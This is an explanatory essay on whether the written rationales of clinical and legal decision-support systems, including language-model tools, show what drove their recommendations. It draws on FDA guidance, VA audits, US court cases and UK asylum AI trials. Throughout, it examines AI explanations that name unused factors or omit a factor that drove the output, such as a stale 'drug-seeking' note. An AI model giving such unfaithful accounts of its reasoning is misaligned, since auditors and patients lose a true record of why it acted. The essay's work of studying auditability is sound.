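# Do the written rationales of clinical and legal decision-support systems show what drove their recommendations?

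## What does a decision-support system record, and what would make its rationale faithful?

A decision-support system is software that makes recommendations about a case to the person formally responsible for deciding it. Hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses and treatments. Insurers use them to review claims, and caseworkers, lawyers and judges use them to sort applications, find precedents or estimate risk. Older systems mostly apply fixed rules or point scores. Many newer ones use a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word.

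Decision-support software often stores a short written account of the reasons for each recommendation. This account is the logged rationale, whichever component produced it. After a complaint or an appeal, it may be the only explanation on file, and auditors read it as evidence of why the system recommended what it did. Its value as evidence depends on how the system generated it and on what other records survive from the same run.

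Many newer systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step selects texts and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. A retrieved record is any document or extract added this way, such as an old clinic note or a passage from a judgment.

### One recommendation, from case entry to log

In an invented case, a man of 44 arrives at an emergency department with back pain, and the doctor asks the system whether to give him an opioid. She enters a pain score of 6 out of 10. The system retrieves five extracts: this morning's imaging report, which describes no fracture; a list of his medicines; a physiotherapist's letter; a passage from the hospital's guideline on pain; and a six-year-old emergency note in which a clinician described him as "drug-seeking". The system advises against the opioid and suggests paracetamol. Its rationale cites only the pain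 score and the imaging. When someone deletes the old note from the input and runs the system again with everything else the same, it recommends the opioid.

The run begins with the doctor's entries, which a hospital normally keeps, though perhaps only in their latest version. If a nurse corrects the pain score an hour later, the file may no longer hold the number the model used.

The software or the model composes a search query from the entries. The wording of the query affects which documents it finds. A query about "back pain imaging" might miss the old emergency note, while one about "previous opioid requests" would probably find it. The search engine then ranks the documents in its index by how well they match and passes on the highest few. A log may keep the query but not the ranking, the extracts that ranked just too low to be passed on, or the state of the index that day. If staff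 have since added or removed documents, the same query can return different extracts.

The text of the selected extracts is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *File search*, the documentation for a ready-made retrieval tool, says that the tool returns its search results only if a developer requests them. The sample response in the documentation includes the query and the answer's citations, but the field for search results is empty. A hospital that kept this default response for the invented case would have the query and a pointer to the imaging report, but no text from the emergency note, because the answer never cited it.

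Next the software combines its standing instructions, the doctor's entries and the five extracts into a single input, the prompt. A complete copy of the prompt would show exactly what text the model received, but logging tools do not necessarily keep one. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lists the model's name and the number of input tokens (words or word fragments) as recommended fields, and the input messages as opt-in. A log with only the recommended fields would give the prompt's length but not its text. Leaving out the text helps protect the patient data in the prompt, but the log then has no record of the old note.

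Many models then generate step-by-step text before the answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The doctor sees the answer on screen, with its reasons and citations. This displayed text is the most likely to reach the file intact, unless the doctor edits it. She may delete a sentence, add her own finding or reverse the advice. If the file contains only the version she signed, nobody can later tell the system's reasons from hers.

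The links recorded in a system's log are not all equally strong evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing the runs of language-model systems, sorts these links by origin. The software records some as it runs, for example that the search returned the old note. People or other models infer some afterwards. Others are only declared in the model's output, such as a stated reason or a generated citation, and Wang and colleagues rank these as the weakest. They point out that the output may cite a passage that played no part in producing it, or may depend on a stored item that it never mentions. Reading the log is therefore not enough to establish that the note changed the advice. That takes an intervention such as ablation, which means removing one part of the input and running the system again to see whether the output changes.

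None of the logging systems in the survey was reported to have signing or other protection against later alteration, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. The survey is a curated selection, and products it does not cover may have such protection.

### Four texts that may all go by the name of rationale

An auditor who opens the "rationale" field of a stored case may be looking at any of four different texts.

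One possible record is the raw reasoning trace, which an organisation can save if it runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a convention for returning the raw trace with the response unless the request excludes it. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning text of its hosted models to customers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Anthropic does not return it for Claude models either, whatever display setting the customer chooses. A hospital that uses a hosted model from either company therefore cannot log the raw trace.

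These companies offer a summary of the reasoning instead. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that did the task writes the summary, and the newest models leave it out by default. The customer then receives an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt for later turns of the conversation. OpenAI includes a summary only if the developer asks for one, and developers also have to turn on Google's "thought summaries". Anthropic states that summarization preserves the key ideas, but customers have no raw text to check that against, and a summary could drop a detail such as one line about a six-year-old note.

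The explanation in the answer is another text, separate from the trace. The model writes it for the reader, usually because the prompt calls for reasons, and it is the text the doctor sees. Anthropic warns that on several recent models, a request to reproduce the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused.

Finally, someone may ask for an explanation afterwards, either a minute later in the same conversation or months later during a review. The request starts a new run of the model. Its input will include the earlier answer but may lack the retrieved extracts, and often lacks the earlier reasoning too. By default, OpenAI does not carry reasoning forward from previous turns on models older than GPT-5.6. From GPT-5.6 onwards it generally does, but not if the customer has since switched to another model family. An auditor who asks this year's model about last year's advice therefore gets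 a reconstruction from whatever text is in the new prompt.

The raw trace has a better claim than the other three to show what drove a recommendation, because the model generates it before the answer and the answer depends partly on it. But Wang and colleagues class it as output the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation behind the recommendation, so a link read off it is still a declared one. Researchers often treat the trace as an explanation anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated that 244 of a sample of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way of making a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, the count was 16 of 42. For law it was one of four, which is too small a sample to support any conclusion.

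### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Readers easily confuse the two. Correctness is separate from both and concerns whether the recommendation is right for the case and whether the statements in the rationale are true.

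In the invented case, the rationale is unfaithful because it omits the old note that changed the recommendation. Every statement in it is true, since the pain score is 6 and the imaging shows no fracture. A colleague would find it convincing, and the advice might even be good medicine. A rationale that gave the note as the reason would have been more faithful, and it would have alarmed any doctor who read it.

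Applying the definition to a log requires a testable stand-in for "reasoning process", and drivers can fill that role. A driver is a part of the input whose removal or change, alone or with other parts, would change the recommendation. Combinations matter when the input contains duplicates. If two old notes both described the man as drug-seeking, deleting either one might change nothing while deleting both reversed the advice, so both would count as drivers. A driver need not be a good reason. Wang and colleagues observe that a false item in a system's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

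A point score makes the idea concrete. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine an urgent-care clinic that uses one to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The rule is

score = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause),

where the ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, troponin is a blood marker of heart damage, and a score of 2 or more sends the patient through. An older patient with an abnormal ECG and raised troponin scores 2.5. When the physician asks why, the nurse answers with the ECG and the troponin. Her answer is faithful in the sense just given. Without either finding the score drops to 1.5 and the recommendation flips, whereas without the points for age it is still 2.

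The imagined clinic later adds a chat assistant, whose rationale cites age and the ECG. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues invented this exchange too, so it isn't evidence about real products, but it illustrates a real difference. Anyone can work out by hand what drove the score, but to find what drove the assistant's advice, the physician would have to change the entries and run it again, probably several times.

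A faithful rationale names the factors that drove the recommendation and presents nothing else as a driver. Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to be causally relevant and complete, which matches this definition, but also sound by the standards of good reasoning. Requiring soundness would make an accurate report of a bad reason count as unfaithful, and auditors need to be able to recognise such reports. If soundness is judged separately, a rationale can be unfaithful by omitting a driver or by presenting something as a driver that was not one, and experiments on medical and legal tasks have found both failures.

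| Failure | The rationale | Removing the item from the input | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named but unused | gives the item as a reason | changes nothing | the imaging report, if the advice stays the same without it |
| Used but unnamed | does not mention the item | changes the recommendation | the old emergency note |

An auditor can at least test for the first failure, because the rationale names the factors to check. When the rationale omits a factor that drove the recommendation, the auditor can't tell from the text where to look, and if the extracts are missing from the log, there may be nothing left to examine.

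In a legal example, also hypothetical, a system advises a tenant's lawyer on whether to settle. It retrieves an old judgment in which a court called the tenant an unreliable witness, and it changes its advice from trial to settlement. The memo it stores cites only the lease and the record of unpaid rent.

Reading a rationale carefully will not reveal either failure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A reader who inspects an explanation is judging its plausibility. Comparing the rationale with an expert's reasons has the same problem, because those reasons show how the model should have decided, and an auditor needs to explain wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Some systems train a separate component on human-written explanations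 to produce the rationale, which favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

Better decisions by users also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They also describe how mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one could do harm in court. A judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, that may be the worst case of all.

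They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be faithful in every instance, because explanations are approximations and lose information. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are, rather than simply judging them faithful or unfaithful, for a particular model and task or for a group of similar inputs. A hospital might find its system's rationales reliable for imaging referrals but unreliable for opioid requests, so it would have to test the two separately.

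## What do auditors of clinical systems take a written rationale to prove?

A reviewer may take a clinical rationale to show any of three things: that the reasons are adequate, that they are true of the patient, or that they drove the output. Reasons are adequate if they include what the relevant rule requires. In the invented case of the man with back pain, the pain score and the imaging might be adequate reasons for refusing an opioid, and both are true of him, but the old emergency note changed the advice.

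Each claim takes different material to check. A reviewer can judge whether a rationale is adequate from its text and the rule alone. She also needs the patient's file to judge whether it is true. She needs the complete input and the means to run the system again to find out what drove the output. Two sets of US rules for clinical software deal mostly with adequacy. Inspectors of veterans' benefits went further and compared a tool's output with medical files, but they did not test what had driven the decisions.

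### The FDA's test for software outside device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, takes some software for health professionals out of that category if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
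2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a practice guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version from three weeks earlier. It does not bind developers, who may satisfy the statute in another way.

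The January revisions changed how the FDA treats urgent decisions. According to the National Law Review, the earlier January version removed most of the language that automatically failed software for time-critical decisions on the third criterion, but left some in place, perhaps by oversight, and the later version deleted a leftover reference. Urgency now mainly makes the fourth criterion harder to meet, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. Software that suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain can therefore stay outside device regulation, but software that does so for acute back pain after trauma or in another emergency cannot. The tool in the invented case could fall inside or outside device regulation.

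The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs.

The agency's examples show how much detail it expects. In one, a program that passes applies practice guidelines to list treatment options for kidney failure. The clinician can see which guidelines the program applies, how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria, and whether any expected input was missing.

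One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it fails because the clinician cannot tell what information from the record it uses, whether its validation data were independent of its training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, discloses its inputs clearly but fails because its users cannot read the full studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match the patient.

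### Could a generated explanation pass?

A generated explanation for one patient could supply only part of the information the FDA recommends. Most of that information, including the description of the validation study, is about the product, and a developer would normally write it once, in the labelling.

The FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, and a language model can easily write a paragraph of that kind. The agency's recommendations on the fourth criterion neither mention nor exclude generated text.

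A rationale that left out the old emergency note would fit poorly with the FDA's guidance. The FDA wants developers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation, and it faulted the mammogram program for not disclosing the key variables. A developer could identify the inputs by showing the doctor all five retrieved extracts. She would then know that the note was in the input, but not that it had reversed the advice. To learn that, she would need a faithful account of the key variables, and the FDA recommends no test of whether the variables in an explanation are the right ones. It does say that some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation and can work with it, but not whether the explanation is faithful.

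The kidney program avoids this difficulty because its logic is written down. A clinician can repeat the matching by hand from the guideline and the patient's results, much as the nurse could with the point score for chest pain. A language model can produce a paragraph in the same form, with a guideline criterion next to each laboratory value, whether or not the matching determined its answer.

One defence of the FDA's approach is that the fourth criterion protects the clinician's own judgement. If she can decide from the pain score, the imaging and the guideline whether an opioid is appropriate, she may not need to know how the software produced its recommendation. This defence is fair when she has time to review that evidence and does so. It is weaker when she gives the recommendation some weight as a second opinion, because she cannot discount the influence of a remark from six years ago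 that nobody has shown her. It also does little for an auditor who later wants to know why the software made that recommendation.

### Source attributes describe the tool

The rules for certifying health-record software require developers to describe the tool itself. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the voluntary certification programme. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use software certified under it, according to the National Law Review.

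A rule from late 2023 requires developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" for predictive decision-support tools, including AI-based ones. These attributes describe how developers built, validated and maintained each tool (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). The requirement applies to tools that developers supply as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

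The California Attorney General (2026) likened source attributes to a nutrition label. Like a label, they are the same for everyone who uses the product. An auditor of the opioid case could learn from them how the developer had validated the tool, and might find reasons to distrust it for patients like this one, but she would learn nothing about the five extracts or the note. Source attributes describe the tool, adequately or not. They don't describe any patient or show what drove any single recommendation.

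Even this duty may disappear under HTI-5, a proposed rule that the health department released in January 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes the rule as fully removing the source-attribute requirements, which the office calls "model card" requirements, from the decision-support criterion. The office presents the wider package as a way to reduce burden and costs. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cites two reasons for removing the model cards: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory position on AI.

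According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change would apply from the effective date of a final rule. The proposal was still pending when The Regulatory Review covered it on 6 August 2026, so the 2023 duty was still in force then.

### Reasons in decisions on survivors' benefits

Agencies that decide individual claims often have to give reasons for each decision. Federal law requires the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to send claimants a notice that summarises the evidence it considered and identifies any findings in their favour. Those findings bind later decision-makers unless they contain a clear and unmistakable error, so the written text has legal force regardless of how the agency produced it.

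Since 2020 the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the VA that handles claims, has automated some grants of monthly payments to the survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected with their service. Software scans the documents, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets them all, the software can grant it and write the decision and the letter without human involvement. Its letters raise the same question about what written reasons prove, although it isn't a decision-support system, because no person decides.

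The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of these grants, drawn from about 8,100 made between September 2023 and August 2024. Half of the 160 involved deaths from high blood pressure. The evidence on file supported the grant in most cases, but all 160 decisions failed the requirements for listing evidence, and 145 of the notification letters omitted the favourable findings. Most decisions listed only the death certificate and left out other documents, such as the evidence that the claimant was the veteran's surviving spouse.

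The marriage evidence seems to have driven the decision, although it was not named. If the rules require a surviving spouse, removing the proof should stop the automatic grant. The inspectors rightly wrote only that the software "may have considered" the missing documents, because they had studied the rules and read the files but had not rerun claims with a document removed. They also found payment errors in nine of the sampled claims, and one cause of such errors was the software's failure to verify a claimant's eligibility. A rule that calls for a document therefore does not prove that the software used it in a particular case.

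The standard for an adequate explanation also changed during the review. At the time of the decisions, VBA's manual required a long narrative explaining each grant, and 159 of the 160 decisions lacked one. In March 2025, the same month the inspectors shared their early findings, the VA removed that requirement for all survivor benefits. Decisions without the narrative would now pass on that point, with no change to the software.

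VBA's own reviewers had missed most of this because their checklist focused on whether the software had extracted the data correctly and whether the grant was right. They did not thoroughly evaluate the evidence cited in the letters and did not review the narratives at all. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate, but staff closed the report the same month without acting on it, reasoning that it was enough to name the certificate in the decision and the application in the letter.

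VBA maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, though it agreed to improve the letters and revise the checklist. It also argued that the checklist for automated claims should never match the manual one, which is meant to catch human variation that fixed rules do not produce. This is reasonable for errors in extraction or logic, since one fix corrects every later case. But it doesn't justify leaving the evidence list unchecked, because a fixed template repeats the same omission in every letter.

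Even a complete list would not have shown which evidence affected the result. The law requires the agency to list the evidence it considered, and an agency can consider a document that has no effect on the result.

### An audit that went back to the medical file

In an earlier review, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), the same VA OIG inspectors compared the evidence a software tool had extracted with veterans' records. The tool was used on claims for a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. It searched treatment records for blood pressure readings and medicines and compiled them into a summary sheet, but made no recommendation. A claims processor read the sheet, was supposed to search the rest of the file as well, and then set the rating.

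The inspectors drew two random samples of 30 claims from the 183 that the project completed between December 2021 and September 2022. They found 11 deficient sheets in the first sample and 17 in the second, or 28 of 60. VBA had encouraged them to look at later claims because it had changed the search software. The samples are too small to conclude with confidence that the sheets got worse, but they show no sign of improvement.

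Some sheets lacked readings or medicines that were in the file, and others contained errors. One gave a blood pressure reading dated 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressures. Another common problem was missing context. A reading taken in an emergency room may be accurate but of little use in assessing a chronic condition. The sheet did not show where the reading came from, so checking only the numbers would not have revealed this problem.

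VBA's internal reviewers had covered 167 of the same 183 claims, and VBA reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor later reviewed 37 sheets and found errors on every one. VBA explained that field staff had noticed deficiencies and referred them, but the project office checked only whether the automation logic was technically faulty, decided it was not, and recorded full accuracy. The internal figure therefore measured whether the software had run as designed, while the inspectors checked whether the sheet matched the patient's file.

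| Rule or audit | Adequate? | True of the patient? | Drove the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Central concern: can the clinician review the basis? | Left largely to the clinician | Key variables expected, but no test recommended |
| Source attributes | Yes, as a description of the tool | Not covered | Not covered |
| Survivors' benefits, 2026 | Checked; all 160 decisions failed on evidence | Grants compared with the evidence on file | Not tested |
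| Blood pressure sheets, 2023 | Checked for missing context | Checked; 28 of 60 sheets deficient | Not tested |

### Did the summary sheet drive the decision?

The inspectors also judged 16 of the 60 rating decisions to be wrong, and asked VBA to monitor the accuracy of the sheets and the decisions together. VBA refused, saying there was "no direct link (or causation)" between decision accuracy and the support technology. The VA OIG review does not settle whether there was a link, because the inspectors had not evaluated the technology, although VBA had urged them to bring in a technologist, and they blamed most of the wrong decisions on something else.

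That other cause was guidance emailed to staff in December 2021, when a project leader told the Boise office that a single blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim. The claims manual, however, required three readings for a disability examination. Processors told the inspectors that they would decide an automated claim differently from a traditional one. VBA's quality staff later re-examined 35 cases decided on one reading, and 27 needed correction. The email may well have changed many ratings, but someone comparing the summary sheets with the medical files would not have found it.

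One case does suggest that a processor relied on the sheet alone. The sheet showed two readings from the same day, one of them high enough for an increased rating. It omitted a third reading from that day, which was in the treatment records and was too low for an increase. The processor granted the increase, and the inspectors concluded that the processor "appeared to have used only" the two readings on the sheet. That is the most natural explanation, and other processors had told the inspectors that colleagues might rely on the sheet alone despite its printed warning. But it is still an inference from the match between the sheet and the decision. The processor might have seen the third reading and misjudged it.

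Formal responsibility does not answer the question either. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences* reports that a VA official assured a House subcommittee that a trained employee, not AI or automation, decides every disability claim. But an employee can make the decision and still depend on the information the software gave her.

The record is more informative when the employee disagrees with the software, because an override at least shows that she did not simply accept its result. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined whether claims processors were right to override warnings and calculator results in the VA's rating software. According to FedScoop's *VA OIG*, a dozen overrides led to more than $67,000 in improper disability payments and medical costs, and the inspectors criticised a lack of justification.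 When an employee agrees with the software, the signed decision does not show whether she followed it or would have reached the same result without it. To find out, the VA could give comparable processors the same file, some with the summary sheet and some without, and compare their ratings.

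## What do courts and auditors of legal systems take a written rationale to prove?

In the United States, a court reviewing a federal agency's decision normally checks the adequacy of the agency's stated reasons, meaning whether they justify the decision. It seldom asks whether those reasons moved the officials, and largely assumes that they did. Two Supreme Court cases, decided 76 years apart, show how that assumption works and what it takes to overcome it.

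### An agency stands or falls on the reasons it gave

The older case began with the reorganisation of a utility holding company. Its managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, was considering successive reorganisation plans. Under the proposed plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud or concealment but concluded that managers had a duty not to trade in the company's shares during a reorganisation. It approved the plan only after an amendment required the managers to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest.

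In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an SEC order affecting company managers in a reorganisation. The SEC had based the order on principles of fairness that it believed courts had already established, but the majority found that courts had established no such rule for managers. The SEC also defended the order by citing its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The majority accepted that this experience might have justified a strict rule, but refused to uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order. The Court had to judge the SEC's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

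Courts do not hold every institution to this rule. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that an appeal court may affirm a correct judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason, and that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated.

The *Chenery* majority's argument was about authority. Congress had asked the SEC to judge what was fair to investors, so a court could not make that judgement itself and then uphold the order. The majority did not argue that reasons written at the time are more honest than later ones. A stated reason can therefore bind an agency whether or not it caused the decision.

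The rule does exclude reasons that an agency's lawyers think of after the decision, which resemble the explanation a language model gives when an auditor questions it months later.

Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the SEC's grounds were already clear. He pointed out that the SEC could now satisfy the Court by changing the form of its decision, and doubted that more words would make its purpose any clearer. His objection also applies to audits that examine only the text of a rationale, because an organisation that fails one can pass the next by writing fuller reasons without changing how it decides.

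### A reasonable explanation that the evidence contradicted

The later case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), concerned the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to reinstate a citizenship question, and states, cities and campaign groups challenged the decision. He said he did so because the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act.

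SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* reports that the Supreme Court found nothing in the Constitution's census clause or the Census Act to forbid the citizenship question. Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York, No. 18-966* (2019) notes that the Court also considered the Secretary's rationale reasonable and reasonably explained. The Court nevertheless voted five to four to send the decision back to the department because it found the rationale contrived.

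The evidence for that finding came from outside the explanation. The Commerce Secretary had presented the request as the reason for his decision, but the Court described materials indicating that his department had gone to great lengths to obtain it from the Justice Department or any other willing agency (passage reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). A reader who had only the request and the Secretary's explanation could not have discovered this.

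The Court contrasted the case with a typical one, in which an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons. Here the only stated reason was enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, and it appeared to be contrived. The contrast suggests that American courts are more tolerant of an agency that leaves out some of its reasons than of one that contrives a reason. A contrived reason resembles a factor that a system names but does not use, while an unstated reason that operated alongside a genuine one is closer to a factor that the system uses but does not name. A system that gave a genuine clinical reason but omitted an old emergency note that also influenced its recommendation would fall into the more tolerated category, although the patient might care more about the note.

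The Court also could not run anything like an ablation by removing the Justice Department's request and asking the Secretary to decide again. The majority inferred what had happened from how the Secretary's department had behaved, and it could do so only because records of that behaviour had survived and reached the courts.

Challengers do not usually get such an inquiry. Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* traces the exception that allowed it here to a 1971 case, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*. It also reports the dissenting justices' objection that the ruling would let challengers attack administrative decisions on pretext alone.

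### Two AI tools in British asylum decisions

The UK's Home Office, or interior ministry, decides asylum claims in writing, and an applicant who is refused can usually appeal to a tribunal. The caseworker must decide whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, considering both what she said at interview and the conditions in the country she left. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview.

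The Home Office has introduced two tools to speed up this reading. Asylum Case Summarisation produces a short summary of the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on particular countries. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing for Parliament, reports that both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and that the search tool was fully rolled out in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

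Neither tool recommends granting or refusing a claim. Like the blood pressure sheets that the VA inspectors examined, they affect what a caseworker reads before she decides the claim and writes the reasons herself.

Each trial in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) took place in two decision-making units and compared caseworkers who had the AI tool with others who did not.

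| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |

The Home Office picked units that were available, so those units may not be typical, and the caseworkers logged their own cases. Only six people answered the survey after the second round of the summary trial, and the evaluators excluded their answers.

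### What the trial of the summaries could detect

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or missing information, and removed them from the trial. The Home Office did not report how many of these contained false statements and how many had omissions.

Three barristers criticised that lack of detail, among other things, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. They found no public explanation of how the specialists measured accuracy or what error rate the Home Office would accept. They considered 9% worryingly high for decisions that might return someone to persecution.

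The 9% figure also affects how to read the other results, because every later finding about the summaries comes from cases in which a specialist had already approved the summary. The trial therefore could not show how often caseworkers would notice a bad summary.

Even with screened summaries, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information. That is six people, if the percentage is based on the 26 survey responses. Only 42% felt the summary gave them the right amount of information, although 77% said it helped them understand the case quickly.

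Some users objected that the summaries lacked references showing where in the transcript each piece of information came from. The designers had left them out to make the trial version technically simpler, and the Home Office said it could reconsider. Without references, a caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary has to search the transcript for its source. References would help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no sentence to attach a reference to.

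Users in the trial reported that the policy search tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, which suggests that the barristers were wrong to assume it had the same defect.

The Home Office also checked whether the tools had affected the quality of decisions by having reviewers examine a sample with Calibre, its quality assurance tool. The reviewers upheld similar proportions of decisions made with and without each tool, and none of the reasons they recorded for failing a decision related to the summary tool. This is some evidence against a large effect on quality. But the evaluation doesn't give the sample size or indicate that the reviewers compared the summaries with the transcripts. Without that comparison, they could easily have attributed an omission by the tool to the caseworker.

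In interviews, caseworkers said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They were well placed to say whether they had knowingly followed a summary, but they could not have reported the effect of a summary leaving out a fact that they had also overlooked in the transcript.

### Why the decision letter need not reveal an omission

Suppose a woman says on page 31 of her interview that police questioned her brother about her after she fled. The summary covers her arrest and her journey but omits the questioning. The caseworker reads the summary, skims the transcript and misses the passage. The caseworker refuses the claim because the woman gave two different dates for her arrest, and the refusal letter describes that discrepancy accurately.

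A reader cannot tell from the letter that it omits the police visit. The caseworker wrote it from the facts she had in mind, and the visit was not among them, so even a complete and honest account of her reasoning would leave it out. In the census case, the officials knew facts that contradicted their explanation, but this caseworker is not concealing anything.

The applicant or her lawyer can obtain the transcript and the audio recording. Comparing these with the letter would show that it does not mention the police visit, but not why. The summary may have omitted the visit, or the caseworker may have read about it and then forgotten it or thought it unimportant. The summary would help to show which happened, but the Home Office does not give it to applicants.

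English law gives the applicant some help. The barristers cite a ruling that courts expect an asylum decision-maker "to show by their reasoning" that she properly considered every factor in the applicant's favour. A letter that ignored the police visit might fail that test, whatever caused the omission. If the caseworker had also written that nobody had looked for the woman since her departure, the letter would contain an error of fact as well, which would be clear from the transcript.

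Either route could lead a court to overturn the refusal without anyone learning that the summary had contributed to it. The Home Office would then reconsider one claim, and the tool might keep omitting similar passages from other interviews.

### The barristers' objections and the minister's answers

Open Rights Group's barristers argue that the law requires an asylum caseworker to consider the relevant evidence herself, and that it is not enough for an AI tool to have processed it. They accept that she may use the tool's summary as an aid, but not in place of considering the original material properly. Their opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, based on public information from before the tool went into full use, and it does not have the authority of a judgment.

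*Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, was given on 28 April, as the summary tool came into operation. The question was how the department ensured that caseworkers did not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that they cannot use the tool by itself to decide one. He described regular quality checks and a feedback process still in preparation, but did not mention screening each summary, which had been done in the trial.

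Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it line by line with the summary. If she reads the summary first, she may pay less attention to passages it did not lead her to expect.

The barristers doubt that caseworkers will read the full transcript, arguing that the tool would save hardly any time if they had to check every summary against it. The trial figures don't fully support this. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes, or 32% of the usual time for reviewing a transcript, which implies that caseworkers took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. Forty-nine minutes is far longer than anyone needs to read a short summary, and users described the summary as a refresher on the basis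 of the claim. Because these figures are averages, some caseworkers may still have barely opened the transcript, and the figures don't show which pages anyone read.

The quality checks may not settle the matter either. According to Norris, one of their questions is whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. Because the question is about whole documents, a reviewer could answer yes for the woman in the example, whose caseworker opened the transcript but missed a single passage.

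The barristers want an audit trail of each step in the decision and technical measures that make caseworkers view the source material, so that reliance on the summaries is easier to detect. The audit trail could prove that a caseworker never opened a particular page, but not that she took in the pages she did open.

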